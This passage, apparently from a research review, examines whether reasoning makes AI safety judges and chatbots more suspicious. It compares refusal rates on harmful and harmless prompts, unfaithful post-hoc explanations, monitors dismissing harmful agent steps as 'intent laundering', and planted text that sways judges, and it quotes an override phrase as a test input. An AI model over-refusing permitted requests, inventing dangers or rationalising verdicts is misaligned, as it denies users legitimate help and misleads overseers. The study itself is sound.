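The flat probe reading is also an average, so it would stay at 0.67 if confidence rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on half the items and fell to 0.37 on the other half. The early token is already part of the reasoning, so the reading there can't show what the guardrail had decided before it began reasoning.

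The near-zero correlation with length is also weak evidence, but for a different reason. Davidson showed that harder moderation cases lead to longer reasoning. If hard cases lower accuracy and longer reasoning raises it, the two effects could cancel out.

### Early decisions in general models

Studies of general-purpose models provide stronger evidence that models can decide early. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* used probes that could predict a model's final answer before it had written any reasoning. The probes were based on the difference between the model's average internal states for different answers. When the researchers shifted the internal state along that difference, the model changed its answer, so what the probes detected influences the outcome.

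*Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a model that had to explain the term "New World Order". Its internal confidence in its answer was very high from the first step, yet it wrote that it needed to "recall the term". In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), researchers cut reasoning short at each sentence to find the point after which the answer no longer changed. Probes could detect this point while the model was still writing, and stopping there reduced accuracy less than stopping at a fixed position. If the answer stops changing partway through a chain, the reasoning after that point was redundant, but the earlier reasoning may still have mattered.

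Decisions about harm may settle sooner than others. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), which covers seven models, predictions of harmfulness stopped improving after roughly 1,000 tokens of reasoning, while predictions in mathematics were still improving at 4,000. But the order reverses when position is measured as a share of the whole reasoning chain, so the comparison doesn't prove much.

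A probe that reads an answer from a model's internal state may also be detecting a candidate the model is about to mention rather than its decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined its internal state just before it mentioned a wrong candidate. A probe trained to predict the candidate the model was about to name was right 96.6% of the time. A probe trained on the same states to predict the model's final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

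A probe can therefore seem to detect a decision when it is detecting the next word. This could affect Na's probe, which was trained on states from just before the guardrail wrote its verdict. The pattern didn't hold when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general knowledge questions. There, the final answer was easier to read than the next mention, but the task and the type of probe were different as well as the model.

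But there is also direct evidence that in some models, the decision isn't fixed before the reasoning starts. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that subtle differences in the opening sentence of these models' reasoning could fully determine whether they refused a request.

### How both findings can hold

The rising curves and the stable verdicts are compatible. The example that went from 9% to 99% came from a general model, whereas Na's guardrails were trained on explanations written to fit a known label. Na argues that such training makes a guardrail more likely to produce reasoning that agrees with its initial verdict.

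Both effects could occur in one guardrail. If an item's score rises from 0.6 to 0.99 in every chain, the curve is steep but the label never changes. The averages also cover different items. Chegini and colleagues averaged over false alarms, while Na's rates cover all inputs, many of them easy cases whose labels no rewording would change.

A decisive test would follow every item in a test set, harmless and harmful, regardless of the judge's final verdict. Researchers would record the judge's verdict without reasoning, then stop its reasoning after each sentence and take two measurements. The first would be the verdict the judge gives when made to answer immediately, as in the experiment by Chegini and colleagues. The second would be how often the judge concludes "Unsafe" when it completes the reasoning from that point perhaps 20 times.

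If reasoning makes the judge more suspicious, the average immediate verdict across all harmless items would shift towards "Unsafe". If reasoning mainly strengthens the judge's first impressions, that average would stay roughly the same while individual scores spread out. If the judge decides before it reasons, the 20 endings would agree from the first sentence onwards and match the verdict it gives without reasoning. To test whether a particular sentence caused a change, the researchers could then delete or replace it and let the judge continue.

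### Right answers that later reasoning undoes

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) did part of this for questions unrelated to safety in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They split models' reasoning into steps at line breaks, stopped it after each step, and forced an answer by adding a sentence in which the model announces that it suddenly has one. They counted a question as a case of harmful overthinking if the answer was right at some step but wrong at the end. If the final answer was also right, they treated the reasoning in between as merely wasteful.

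In five models that read images, harmful overthinking affected about 10% of questions on average across six test sets. It was more common in two text models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and AIME 2025, a mathematics contest.

| Model and test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with full reasoning | Right at some step | Right at some step, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
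| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Reasoning still helped a great deal overall. The figures in the "right at some step" column also can't be achieved in practice, because stopping at the right moment requires knowing the answer. Stopping the image models once their answer had stayed the same for five steps, a rule that could be used in practice, lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3% and raised harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%.

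Some of these early right answers must be luck, since a model that keeps switching between four options will sometimes land on the right one. But luck can't explain all of them, because the rate was higher on questions without options (24%, compared with 11% for multiple choice), where a lucky guess is much less likely.

The measure would be a poor fit for a safety judge, because such a judge usually has only two labels. If it changes its verdict even once and ends up wrong, it must have been right at some point. A more useful measure would compare how often reasoning turns right verdicts into wrong ones with how often it turns wrong ones into right ones, separately for harmless and harmful items.

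Caldarella and colleagues classified the errors in 4,842 reasoning chains from the image models. For each chain, they located the last step where the answer was still right and had another model compare the reasoning at that step with the final text. Models misread the image or reasoned badly more often than they made arithmetic errors, which were never the most common kind for any model on any test set. One model correctly counted six bricks, then wrote that two were missing on the right side and changed its answer to five. Another correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, although it had explained that herring would increase.

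*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern that creates opportunities for such errors. In this pattern, called Explorer, a model may find the right answer early but go on considering alternatives. A safety judge that does this might pass a message at first and then keep looking for ways it could be dangerous.

### Whether judges invent harm

The missing bricks were an invented observation, and safety judges sometimes invent dangers in a similar way. The reasoning about "Hey, I have a query" in Chegini and colleagues' experiment is a documented case. It is much harder to tell how common such cases are, because most error analyses describe the text the judge flagged but not what the judge wrote about it.

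*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of imagined context. It starts from harmless online comments that models had wrongly called toxic, such as "Yes you are", which GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged. Offensive words explained only some of these errors, since about half of GPT-4o's false alarms contained none.

The researchers then asked three models who had most likely written each comment and in what situation. For each model, they compared the scenarios for up to 5,000 false alarms with those for 5,000 harmless comments it had passed. The false-alarm scenarios featured debate, conspiracy and politics more prominently. GPT-4 Turbo added such topics most strongly, even though it raised fewer false alarms. In another experiment, putting a topic cue before a comment changed the false-alarm rate, so these associations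 can influence verdicts.

This is evidence that models fill in missing context in ways that are associated with false alarms. It isn't evidence that judges write such scenarios spontaneously, because Wang and colleagues asked for one every time. They treat the scenarios as a probe of the model's associations, not as its actual reasons. They also asked GPT to explain some of its false alarms, and it replied that "Can you read?" was probably written by someone who wanted to belittle another person. But the prompt had already called the comment toxic and asked for a vivid description of the person who wrote it.

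Other analyses mostly trace false alarms to the wording of the input. *TRACE* attributes most of them to security terms such as "disarm" and "webshell", which guardrails mistook for violations. The classifier introduced in *GLiGuard* (2026) wrongly flagged innocent uses of "punish" and "burn it down", as well as harmless requests that began with a phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions". A classifier can't write far-fetched scenarios, so judges don't need reasoning to be oversuspicious. *GLiGuard* also found that many of its apparent false alarms had debatable labels. Some prompts labeled safe in the test set mentioned covert poisoning or planned theft, and suspicion of those would hardly be far-fetched.

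Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) designed the training data for *StepGuard*, a guardrail for AI agents, to counter similar shortcuts. The data includes examples in which an agent uses a sensitive tool for a harmless purpose, and others in which it notices a threat and handles it safely. Without these, a guardrail could learn to treat the tool or the threat itself as proof of misbehaviour.

*Reflect-Guard* (2026) comes closer to testing what reasoning adds, since its guardrail reflects on a prompt before judging it. Unlike Llama-8B and Qwen-14B, this guardrail became more suspicious. Compared with the baseline, false alarms rose from 34 to 142, while misses fell from 291 to 103. All 108 additional false alarms came from harmless prompts that resembled attacks because they used fiction, role-play or the language of computer security. One was about a story set at DEF CON, a hacking conference.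 The paper doesn't count how often the reflections contained an invented danger.

Judges can also invent innocent intent. When the same guardrail missed a harmful prompt, its reflection typically described the intent as "educational" or "benign". *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can foresee an agent's next harmful step, sorts the reasoning behind misses into four kinds of failure, including "intent laundering". In the printed example, a Qwen3 monitor correctly noticed that an "intermediary account" might enable misuse, then dismissed the concern: "Without evidence of intent to exploit, this is a neutral, common practice."

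Results from *AICompanionBench* (2026), which uses conversations between people and AI companions, don't suggest that thinking usually leads judges to find harm in many more harmless conversations. This is a rough check, but the false-alarm rates cover all the harmless conversations, so they avoid the selection problem. With thinking on, the larger of DeepSeek's two v4 models flagged 8% of these conversations instead of 6%, and the smaller flagged 18% instead of 15%. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B flagged 12%, while the ordinary version flagged 69%. The two Qwen versions may also differ in training, or the thinking version may flag less of everything, including harmful conversations.

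A judge can imagine a harmful use without flagging the prompt. The guardrail in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) weighs a safe reading of every prompt against an unsafe one, and it wrongly flagged only 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. That is encouraging, though asking Llama-8B for arguments on both sides had helped it only a little at a strict threshold.

It is well documented that some judges cite dangers that the input doesn't support, but it is still a conjecture that these invented dangers cause a large share of false alarms. To test this, readers would need to take a random sample of false alarms and code the full reasoning behind each one for unsupported dangers. They would also need to code a sample of harmless items that the judge passed, because the judge's reasoning may raise remote harms just as often in those and then dismiss them.

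### When the explanation comes after the verdict

Even a careful count couldn't show that the invented dangers caused the false alarms, because a judge's written reasoning may not be what produced its verdict. The guardrail in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reasons in hidden steps and reconstructs the text only on demand, so the text plays no part in the verdict. When people checked 100 reconstructions, 72 preserved all three parts of the reasoning (the safe reading, the unsafe reading and the weighing of the two). An operator who read one of the other 28 would get an incomplete account.

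Ordinary judges can also base their reasons on something other than the evidence. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges the same pairs of summaries with true, swapped or meaningless labels, and found that both the rankings and the explanations could change to fit the label.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports an experiment that steered models towards wrong answers. The models sometimes made up false premises to support the wrong answer, and sometimes wrote reasoning from which it didn't follow. A safety judge might likewise lean towards "Unsafe" because of a word like "webshell" and then invent a dangerous scenario to match. The scenario would then be a result of the false alarm, and an instruction not to speculate could remove it from the reasoning without changing the verdict.

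## Reasoning models deciding whether to refuse

A chatbot also has to assess whether a request is harmful to decide whether to answer it. Researchers have tested that decision with and without reasoning, in some models far larger than any of the guardrails above. If we count a refusal as a flag, we can compare the results with those for judges. Refusing a harmless request is a false alarm, and answering a harmful one is a miss.

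Refusals are only indirect evidence of how a chatbot judges a request, because it is trained to be helpful as well as to refuse and may recognise harm but answer anyway. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that models often recognised the malicious intent behind cybersecurity requests but still gave instructions that someone could carry out. A chatbot can also refuse for reasons other than harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by the reason the model gives, including a lack of ability and the developer's rules. A guardrail that only returns a label has no request to fulfil, so reasoning could change a chatbot's refusals without having the same effect on a guardrail's flags.

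### Five pairs of chatbots

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous manuscript submitted to the language-modelling conference COLM, compares 18 models. Ten of them form five pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same developer. In each of three runs, every model received 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 harmless prompts that sound dangerous from OR-Bench. Other language models decided whether each answer was a refusal.

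The manuscript's main score is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, which is Youden's J applied to refusals. The table gives both rates, averaged over the runs, and the d' (discrimination) and c (threshold, where higher is more lenient) calculated from these averages.

| Ordinary → reasoning model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
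| GPT-4.1 Mini → o4-mini | 90% → 96% | 7% → 49% | 2.76 → 1.78 | 0.10 → −0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 78% → 85% | 24% → 14% | 1.48 → 2.12 | −0.03 → 0.02 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct → Thinking | 95% → 89% | 31% → 46% | 2.14 → 1.33 | −0.57 → −0.56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → 2.5 Flash | 97% → 91% | 32% → 39% | 2.35 → 1.62 | −0.71 → −0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B → QwQ 32B | 75% → 78% | 3% → 4% | 2.56 → 2.52 | 0.60 → 0.49 |

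OpenAI's o4-mini looks like the kind of suspicious reasoning model that critics worry about. It refuses slightly more harmful prompts than GPT-4.1 Mini but seven times as many harmless ones. A lower threshold can't fully explain the difference. Under the bell-curve assumptions, if GPT-4.1 Mini kept its discrimination but lowered its threshold enough to match o4-mini's 96% refusal rate on harmful prompts, it would refuse about 16% of harmless ones. o4-mini refuses 49%. On harmful prompts alone, o4-mini ranks third of 17 models, but it falls to 16th when refusals of harmless prompts count against it.

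DeepSeek R1 shows the opposite result. It refuses more harmful prompts than V3 and fewer harmless ones, with almost the same threshold, so it is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

With Qwen3, the threshold also stays the same, but the thinking version is worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. It refuses fewer harmful prompts and more harmless ones, and a change of threshold alone could not cause both. The net changes understate how often the two versions disagree. Out of 300 harmless prompts, the thinking version refused 73 that the ordinary version answered, and answered 27 that the ordinary version refused. Out of 300 harmful prompts, it answered 30 that the ordinary version refused, and refused 10 that the ordinary version answered.

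The Gemini pair shows a similar but smaller decline, and the two models in the last pair hardly differ. With 100 prompts of each kind per run, the test can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.14 or more in the combined score, so the manuscript treats both pairs as ties.

### What else differs within the pairs

The models in a pair differ in more than reasoning. GPT-4.1 Mini and o4-mini are separate products, the two Gemini models belong to different generations, and QwQ has fewer than half the parameters of its partner. The two Qwen3 versions are the closest match. The manuscript describes them as one base model with a thinking toggle but also lists them as separate models, so their later training may differ.

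The length limits also differed, at 4,000 tokens for reasoning models and 500 for ordinary models. A grader could mistake a response cut off by the limit for a refusal.

R1's advantage over V3 may also depend on temperature. R1 refused 14% of harmless prompts at temperature 0 and 28% at 0.7, while the other four models in that test changed little. The test didn't include V3, so we don't know whether R1 would still beat it at 0.7.

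The manuscript also tests the effect of reasoning by instructing seven reasoning models to answer directly. Only o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped reasoning. The combined score of o4-mini fell from 0.45 to 0.22, while Gemini's barely moved. The five models that kept reasoning lost 0.20 on average, almost as much as o4-mini, so the instruction itself may have changed how the models handled requests. This weakens the evidence that o4-mini benefits from reasoning, although its score should have risen if reasoning were what made it refuse too much.

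The 49% false-alarm rate is also a poor guide to ordinary use, since OR-Bench is designed to provoke such refusals. In a small test in the manuscript, o4-mini refused none of 25 real messages to ChatGPT that were harmless but had set off OpenAI's moderation classifier. A model that refused such messages 49% of the time would almost never accept all 25, so o4-mini's refusal rate must depend heavily on the type of prompt.

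### Deliberation and quick assessment

The manuscript also uses GPT-4o-mini to sort 2,844 reasoning texts into three classes. In deliberative reasoning, the model treats the decision to answer or refuse as an open question and weighs both sides. In assessment-only reasoning, it considers the request but treats the decision as obvious. Minimal reasoning contains little or nothing about safety.

| Class of reasoning | Share of texts | Harmful refused | Harmless answered | d' | c |
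|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative | 61% | 81% | 81% | 1.76 | 0.00 |
| Assessment-only | 18% | 61% | 97% | 2.16 | 0.80 |
| Minimal | 21% | 59% | 89% | 1.45 | 0.50 |

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* calls assessment-only reasoning "a diagnostic red flag" because it is associated with many misses. Yet models that reasoned this way were about as accurate overall as models that deliberated (79% against 81%, weighting both kinds of prompt equally), and their d' was no lower. The two groups differed most in their threshold for refusing. Models that deliberated refused more prompts of both kinds, which is an improvement only if a miss is sufficiently worse than a false alarm.

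A further analysis in the manuscript, which seems to support deliberation, adds nothing new because its numbers follow from the table. It reports that 94.5% of refusals but only 71.8% of answers were correct after assessment-only reasoning, while both figures were close to 80% after deliberation. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a model that refuses 61% of the harmful ones and 3% of the harmless ones will be right in about 95% of its refusals and 71% of its answers.

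It is also unclear whether the style of reasoning causes the difference. The gap persists on 297 prompts where some models deliberated and others only assessed, so the difficulty of the prompts doesn't explain it. But a model may write only a short assessment because it already leans towards answering. The classifier also read the reasoning, which often reveals the decision.

Deliberating more often doesn't necessarily make a model better at deciding whether to refuse. Qwen3's thinking version deliberated in 85% of its texts and R1 in 68%. On prompts where both deliberated, R1 refused 95% of the harmful ones and answered 73% of the harmless ones, while Qwen3 refused 86% and answered 57%. When someone asked about other ways into a restricted building "keeping in mind safety", R1 answered and Qwen3 refused. Qwen3 also made the opposite mistake, writing "educational" ransomware code that R1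 refused to write.

### The same chatbot with thinking on and off

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* avoids mismatched pairs by testing each of four open models with thinking on and off. The researchers used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), and 2,885 harmless prompts of the kind that provoke refusals. They sampled 32 answers per prompt in each mode and took the majority outcome.

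Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same outcome in both modes. Where thinking changed the outcome, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning mostly switched from refusing to answering, so they answered more harmful prompts but refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b instead refused more of both. None of the four models clearly improved on both harmful and harmless prompts.

The same researchers also varied how long the models reasoned, which makes this the closest thing to an effort sweep that covers both kinds of error. In some runs, they cut the reasoning off at set fractions of its natural length and made the model answer. In others, they prevented the model from ending its reasoning. As the reasoning approached its natural length, gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more, while the other models tended to answer more. Forcing them past that point made little difference.

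Cutting off a model's reasoning isn't quite the same as setting it to low effort, since a model at low effort can plan to be brief. Even so, the results suggest that longer reasoning doesn't consistently make models more or less likely to refuse. OpenAI built the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss-20b, so someone should test whether this guardrail model also becomes more suspicious as it reasons for longer.

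Whether the model would refuse was largely predictable before it had written any visible reasoning. A probe on its internal state at the first reasoning token predicted refusal with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on answers) of 76% to 88%. After the first fifth of a chain, different continuations rarely led to different outcomes. In 15% to 34% of chains, the written reasoning switched at least once between leaning towards an answer and leaning towards a refusal, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no significant effect on the outcome. Operators therefore shouldn't take hesitation in a model's reasoning as a sign that the decision was close.

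Gao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3 models of different sizes. Thinking made the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) give riskier answers. It made mid-sized models safer, with more refusals and less usable instructions, but made the largest model (235 billion parameters) riskier. The researchers blame an "always-help" tendency that leads large models to treat malicious requests as reasonable.

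This explanation is based on one very large model, and it fits poorly with the 18-model comparison. In that comparison, too, the thinking version of Qwen3 235B answered more harmful prompts than the ordinary version, but it also refused more harmless ones, which eagerness to help wouldn't explain. *SafeRBench* can't be used to check for this pattern because all 1,128 of its prompts are harmful. The benefit to mid-sized models may also depend on the prompts, since Qwen3-8B answered more jailbreaks with thinking on.

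Li and colleagues compared newer commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with and without reasoning. All 200 of their prompts were harmful, so the test can't show whether reasoning changes how often these models refuse harmless requests.

*UtilityBench* (2026) covers the broader decision of whether to answer a question or decline when wrongly answering and wrongly declining are not equally bad. In all four models that it compares with and without thinking, thinking raised the share of questions answered, including questions the model should have declined. The models also got more of the answerable questions right, so the overall benefit varied. Thinking made these models less cautious, but the questions aren't mainly about harm.

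All these comparisons assume that a model does no reasoning with thinking off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still averaged 4,062 tokens on competition mathematics with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with it on. If a model also works through a sensitive request in its visible answer, an on/off test will understate the effect of reasoning.

### How training sets the threshold

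The differences between R1, o4-mini and gpt-oss-20b may mean that training matters more than reasoning itself. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* tests this by comparing R1 with a smaller model that learned to imitate R1's reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, including a stage that rewarded harmlessness in both its reasoning and its final answers, but the smaller model did not go through such a stage.

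In a single run of this comparison, both models refused 8% of harmless prompts, but R1 refused 85% of harmful ones and the imitator 65%. The imitator's reasoning was longer, at about 4,700 characters compared with R1's 3,500. The manuscript concludes that imitation transfers the format of safety reasoning but not the judgement.

That may be right, but R1 and the imitator have different base models, and R1 has 671 billion parameters to the imitator's 32 billion. According to the manuscript, V3 is as large as R1 and still scores no better than the imitator, so size alone doesn't guarantee good judgement. The imitator's smaller size could still have contributed to its misses. o4-mini and Qwen3 probably went through reinforcement learning too, according to the manuscript, so reinforcement learning alone can't be sufficient. The particular reward may matter, but R1 is the only example of success.

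Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, directly varied the training of four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each version was trained on 1,000 safe responses to harmful prompts and 100 responses to harmless ones. The versions differed mainly in the reasoning in the safe responses, but the answers also varied, because R1 wrote some sets, GPT-4o wrote others, and the version without reasoning used one fixed refusal. The next table averages the results over the four models. Misses are unsafe answers to 50 harmful questions, asked plainly and in two kinds of jailbreak, and false alarms are refusals of 150 harmless prompts.

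| Reasoning in the safety training | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| R1's ordinary reasoning | 40.8% | 1.9% |
| R1's reasoning, with instructions to refuse firmly | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| Short reasoning | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| A checklist of eight kinds of harm | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| None, only a fixed refusal | 31.5% | 4.8% |

Short reasoning and the checklist worked about as well as R1's long reasoning. The long reasoning included more discussion of alternative readings of the request, such as whether the user was just curious, but this seldom changed the conclusion. Removing the reasoning altogether was less reliable. In one model, misses stayed at 63%. In another, they fell to 1%, but the model's score on a coding test dropped from 64% to 26%.

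The experiment also shows that hesitation can make a model more lenient. In much of R1's ordinary reasoning, the model rejected the harmful request but wavered over an innocent part of the prompt, such as playing a character. When Zhang and colleagues removed every other risky pattern from the training data, a 7B model's miss rate stayed at about 45%. It fell to 21% when they removed the wavering too. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* treats deliberation as a condition for good refusals, but here training on one form of deliberation made a model more likely to give in.

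The harmless examples had at least as much influence on false alarms as the style of reasoning. Without those 100 examples, the 7B model missed only 1% to 2% of harmful prompts but refused up to 54.7% of harmless ones. With them, it missed 4% to 7% and refused at most 12%. So a developer can make a model far more suspicious without changing how long it reasons. (The harmless training and test prompts both came from XSTest, so the false-alarm rates might be higher on other kinds of prompt.)

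*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the content of the training responses. Models trained on explanations of why a request was harmful, without a statement of refusal, answered far more of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and still answered few that were actually harmful. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt made only small and inconsistent differences, whichever kind of response the model was trained on.

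Telling a model to think about safety has a large effect on how often it refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tested this by starting the models' reasoning with "Let's think about safety first". Olmo-3-7B-Think then answered 31% of harmful prompts instead of 71%, but it also refused 49% of harmless prompts instead of 21%. Phi-4-Reasoning answered 32% of harmful prompts instead of 47%, and refused 72% of harmless ones instead of 39%. The content of the reasoning may matter more than the amount.

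The researchers tested nine such safety methods, six of which involved further training, and none lowered both error rates in any of the four models. They conclude that the methods mostly reduce one error by increasing the other, which is true of the rates but understates some of the gains in discrimination. One training method, RAPO, cut Olmo's misses from 71% to 18% and raised its false alarms from 21% to 50%, which increased d' from 0.26 to 0.93. The sentence about safety raised d' to 0.53 in Olmo but lowered it from 0.36 to −0.11 in Phi-4-Reasoning, which then refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones.

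## Tests that plant a bias for the judge to resist

Starting a chatbot's reasoning with one sentence about safety changed how often it refused. Other researchers plant text in the material a judge reads and count how often its verdict changes. Reasoning usually makes judges harder to sway in these tests. But a judge that is hard to sway may still flag too much, and most of the tests can't detect this because the judge picks the better of two answers.

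### How one pair of answers isolates a bias

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, illustrate the method with two answers about decimals. The first answer is that 0.9 is larger than 0.11, which is correct, and the second is that 0.11 is larger. A judge compares the two and picks the first. The researchers then add a claim that 90% of people prefer the second answer, and the judge compares them again. Neither answer has changed, so if the judge now picks the second, the cause must be the added claim or chance.

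The same pair can test other biases. The researcher can swap the order of the answers, make the wrong one longer, or have it cite an invented book.

Running the judge several times on identical input shows how much its verdicts vary by chance. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this with judges of harmful replies in *Style Over Substance*. DeepSeek's chat model gave inconsistent verdicts on 4.8% of unchanged replies, while no planted text overturned more than 3.5% of its correct verdicts. Without the repeated runs, those overturned verdicts might have looked like a bias.

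### The same small judge with thinking on and off

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared three small Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) with thinking on and off. The judges chose the better of two answers from RewardBench, a collection with separate sets for ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. For the largest model, the researchers also measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a planted change.

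| Planted change | All sets, off → on | Hard chat, off → on | Safety, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 83.4% → 91.3% | 72.8% → 80.0% | 88.9% → 93.4% |
| Claimed majority view | 86.6% → 91.8% | 79.2% → 84.4% | 90.3% → 93.7% |
| Named author, such as "ChatGPT" | 91.2% → 93.2% | 85.7% → 83.7% | 94.9% → 95.7% |
| Author's social group | 87.8% → 93.2% | 79.3% → 87.9% | 92.3% → 93.9% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.2% → 93.8% | 84.1% → 89.1% | 93.6% → 94.0% |
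| Worse answer made longer | 73.9% → 83.5% | 59.5% → 71.9% | not tested |

Jayarao and colleagues report that thinking raised the judge's consistency by 5 to 12 points on hard chat. This is true for five of the six changes, but when the prompt named an author, thinking lowered consistency by two points. On safety items, the gains were only 0.5 to 4.5 points, partly because the judge was already fairly consistent without thinking.

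Better accuracy probably explains some of the improvement. Thinking raised accuracy on hard chat from 60.1% to 78.8%. A judge that is close to guessing can change its verdict for almost any reason, so thinking may have helped mainly by making the better answer clearer rather than by helping the judge ignore the planted text.

On safety items, thinking raised the 4B model's accuracy from 84.2% to 87.7% and used about 1.5 times the computation. With a written rubric and no thinking, the model reached 95.3% using about 1.3 times the computation. The rubric described what a proper refusal looks like and also covered needless refusals of harmless requests. It helped the 1.7B model too, but not the smallest one. An operator of a small safety judge should therefore probably try a clearer policy before turning on thinking.

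### Biases that remain in large reasoning models

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested larger judges. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and ordinary Llama 3.3 with a Llama model trained on R1's reasoning, and they also tested GPT-4o. Four of their eight test sets contained pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. The other four contained ten-option exam questions.

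All the judges lost accuracy on the preference sets when the prompt claimed that most people favoured the wrong answer. R1 lost 20.5 points on average and V3 lost 32.5, while the reasoning version of Llama lost 28 and the ordinary version 36.5. The reasoning model therefore lost less in each family, although the paper's text describes reasoning models as more vulnerable to majority opinion. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, lost only 7 points, so reasoning wasn't the only thing that mattered.

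An invented expert who endorsed a wrong answer lowered scores more on the exam questions. R1 lost fewer points on average than V3 (11 versus 22), but the reasoning version of Llama lost more than the ordinary version (20 versus 14).

Distraction also affected both kinds of judge. In one example, the planted sentence was "Answer A will go hiking this weekend", and R1 reasoned about what it meant instead of comparing the answers. On the preference set where distraction did the most harm, attaching such a sentence to the better answer cut R1's accuracy from 68% to 56% and V3's from 70% to 40%.

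Both DeepSeek models also favoured whichever answer came second. On the preference sets, R1 was 11 points more accurate on average when the right answer was second, and V3 was 34.5 points more accurate.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the models treat the first answer as intermediate reasoning and the second as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, which strengthened the DeepSeek models' preference for the second. They call this superficial reflection bias. They present it as a weakness of reasoning models, but V3, which is not a reasoning model, shows it too.

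Zhou, Huang and colleagues later put the same phrase between a better first answer and a worse second one. R1 lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts, OpenAI's o4-mini lost 8.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model, lost 33.7%. So phrases that sound like careful thought can sway reasoning judges, but they don't seem to sway them more than other judges.

### JudgeBiasBench and newer judges

That test is part of JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark by Zhou, Huang and colleagues that covers 12 biases with 4,504 items. Its main measure is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the planted change. The table also includes wrong verdicts that become correct.

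| Judge | Correct verdicts lost | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 444 | 222 | 222 |
| o4-mini | 12.3% | 476 | 273 | 203 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 12.4% | 437 | 340 | 97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.2% | 766 | 303 | 463 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 886 | 416 | 470 |

The researchers conclude that strong reasoning helps judges resist bias, citing Claude, R1 and o4-mini. But Kimi K2 Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, lost about the same share of correct verdicts as o4-mini. If verdicts changed only by chance, about as many would go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the net loss, which subtracts the first group from the second, is a better guide to bias. Kimi did better than R1 and o4-mini on that measure, though net loss can miss biases that cancel each other out. The judges also differ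 in size and training as well as reasoning.

Newer judges no longer show some of these biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position or majority bias in five language-model judges from 2026, but all five still had a verbosity bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), however, found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Both results could be right, because a judge can change its verdicts when the answers are reordered without consistently favouring one position.

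None of these comparisons gradually increases the amount of reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) did, but it tested decisions rather than judging, using scenarios that can trigger biases such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. It raised the thinking limit from zero to 8,192 tokens, and no model's bias reliably fell as its reasoning grew. But in *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values influence their answers, higher effort reduced bias in two tasks.

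### Remedies that may overcorrect

Wang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt to reduce bias: a warning about the specific biases, five worked examples of unbiased judging, and a general instruction to check for bias. The table gives average accuracy across their five models after a planted claim.

| Planted claim and test set | No remedy | Warning | Examples | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
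| Majority view, preferences | 47% | 66% | 74% | 57% |
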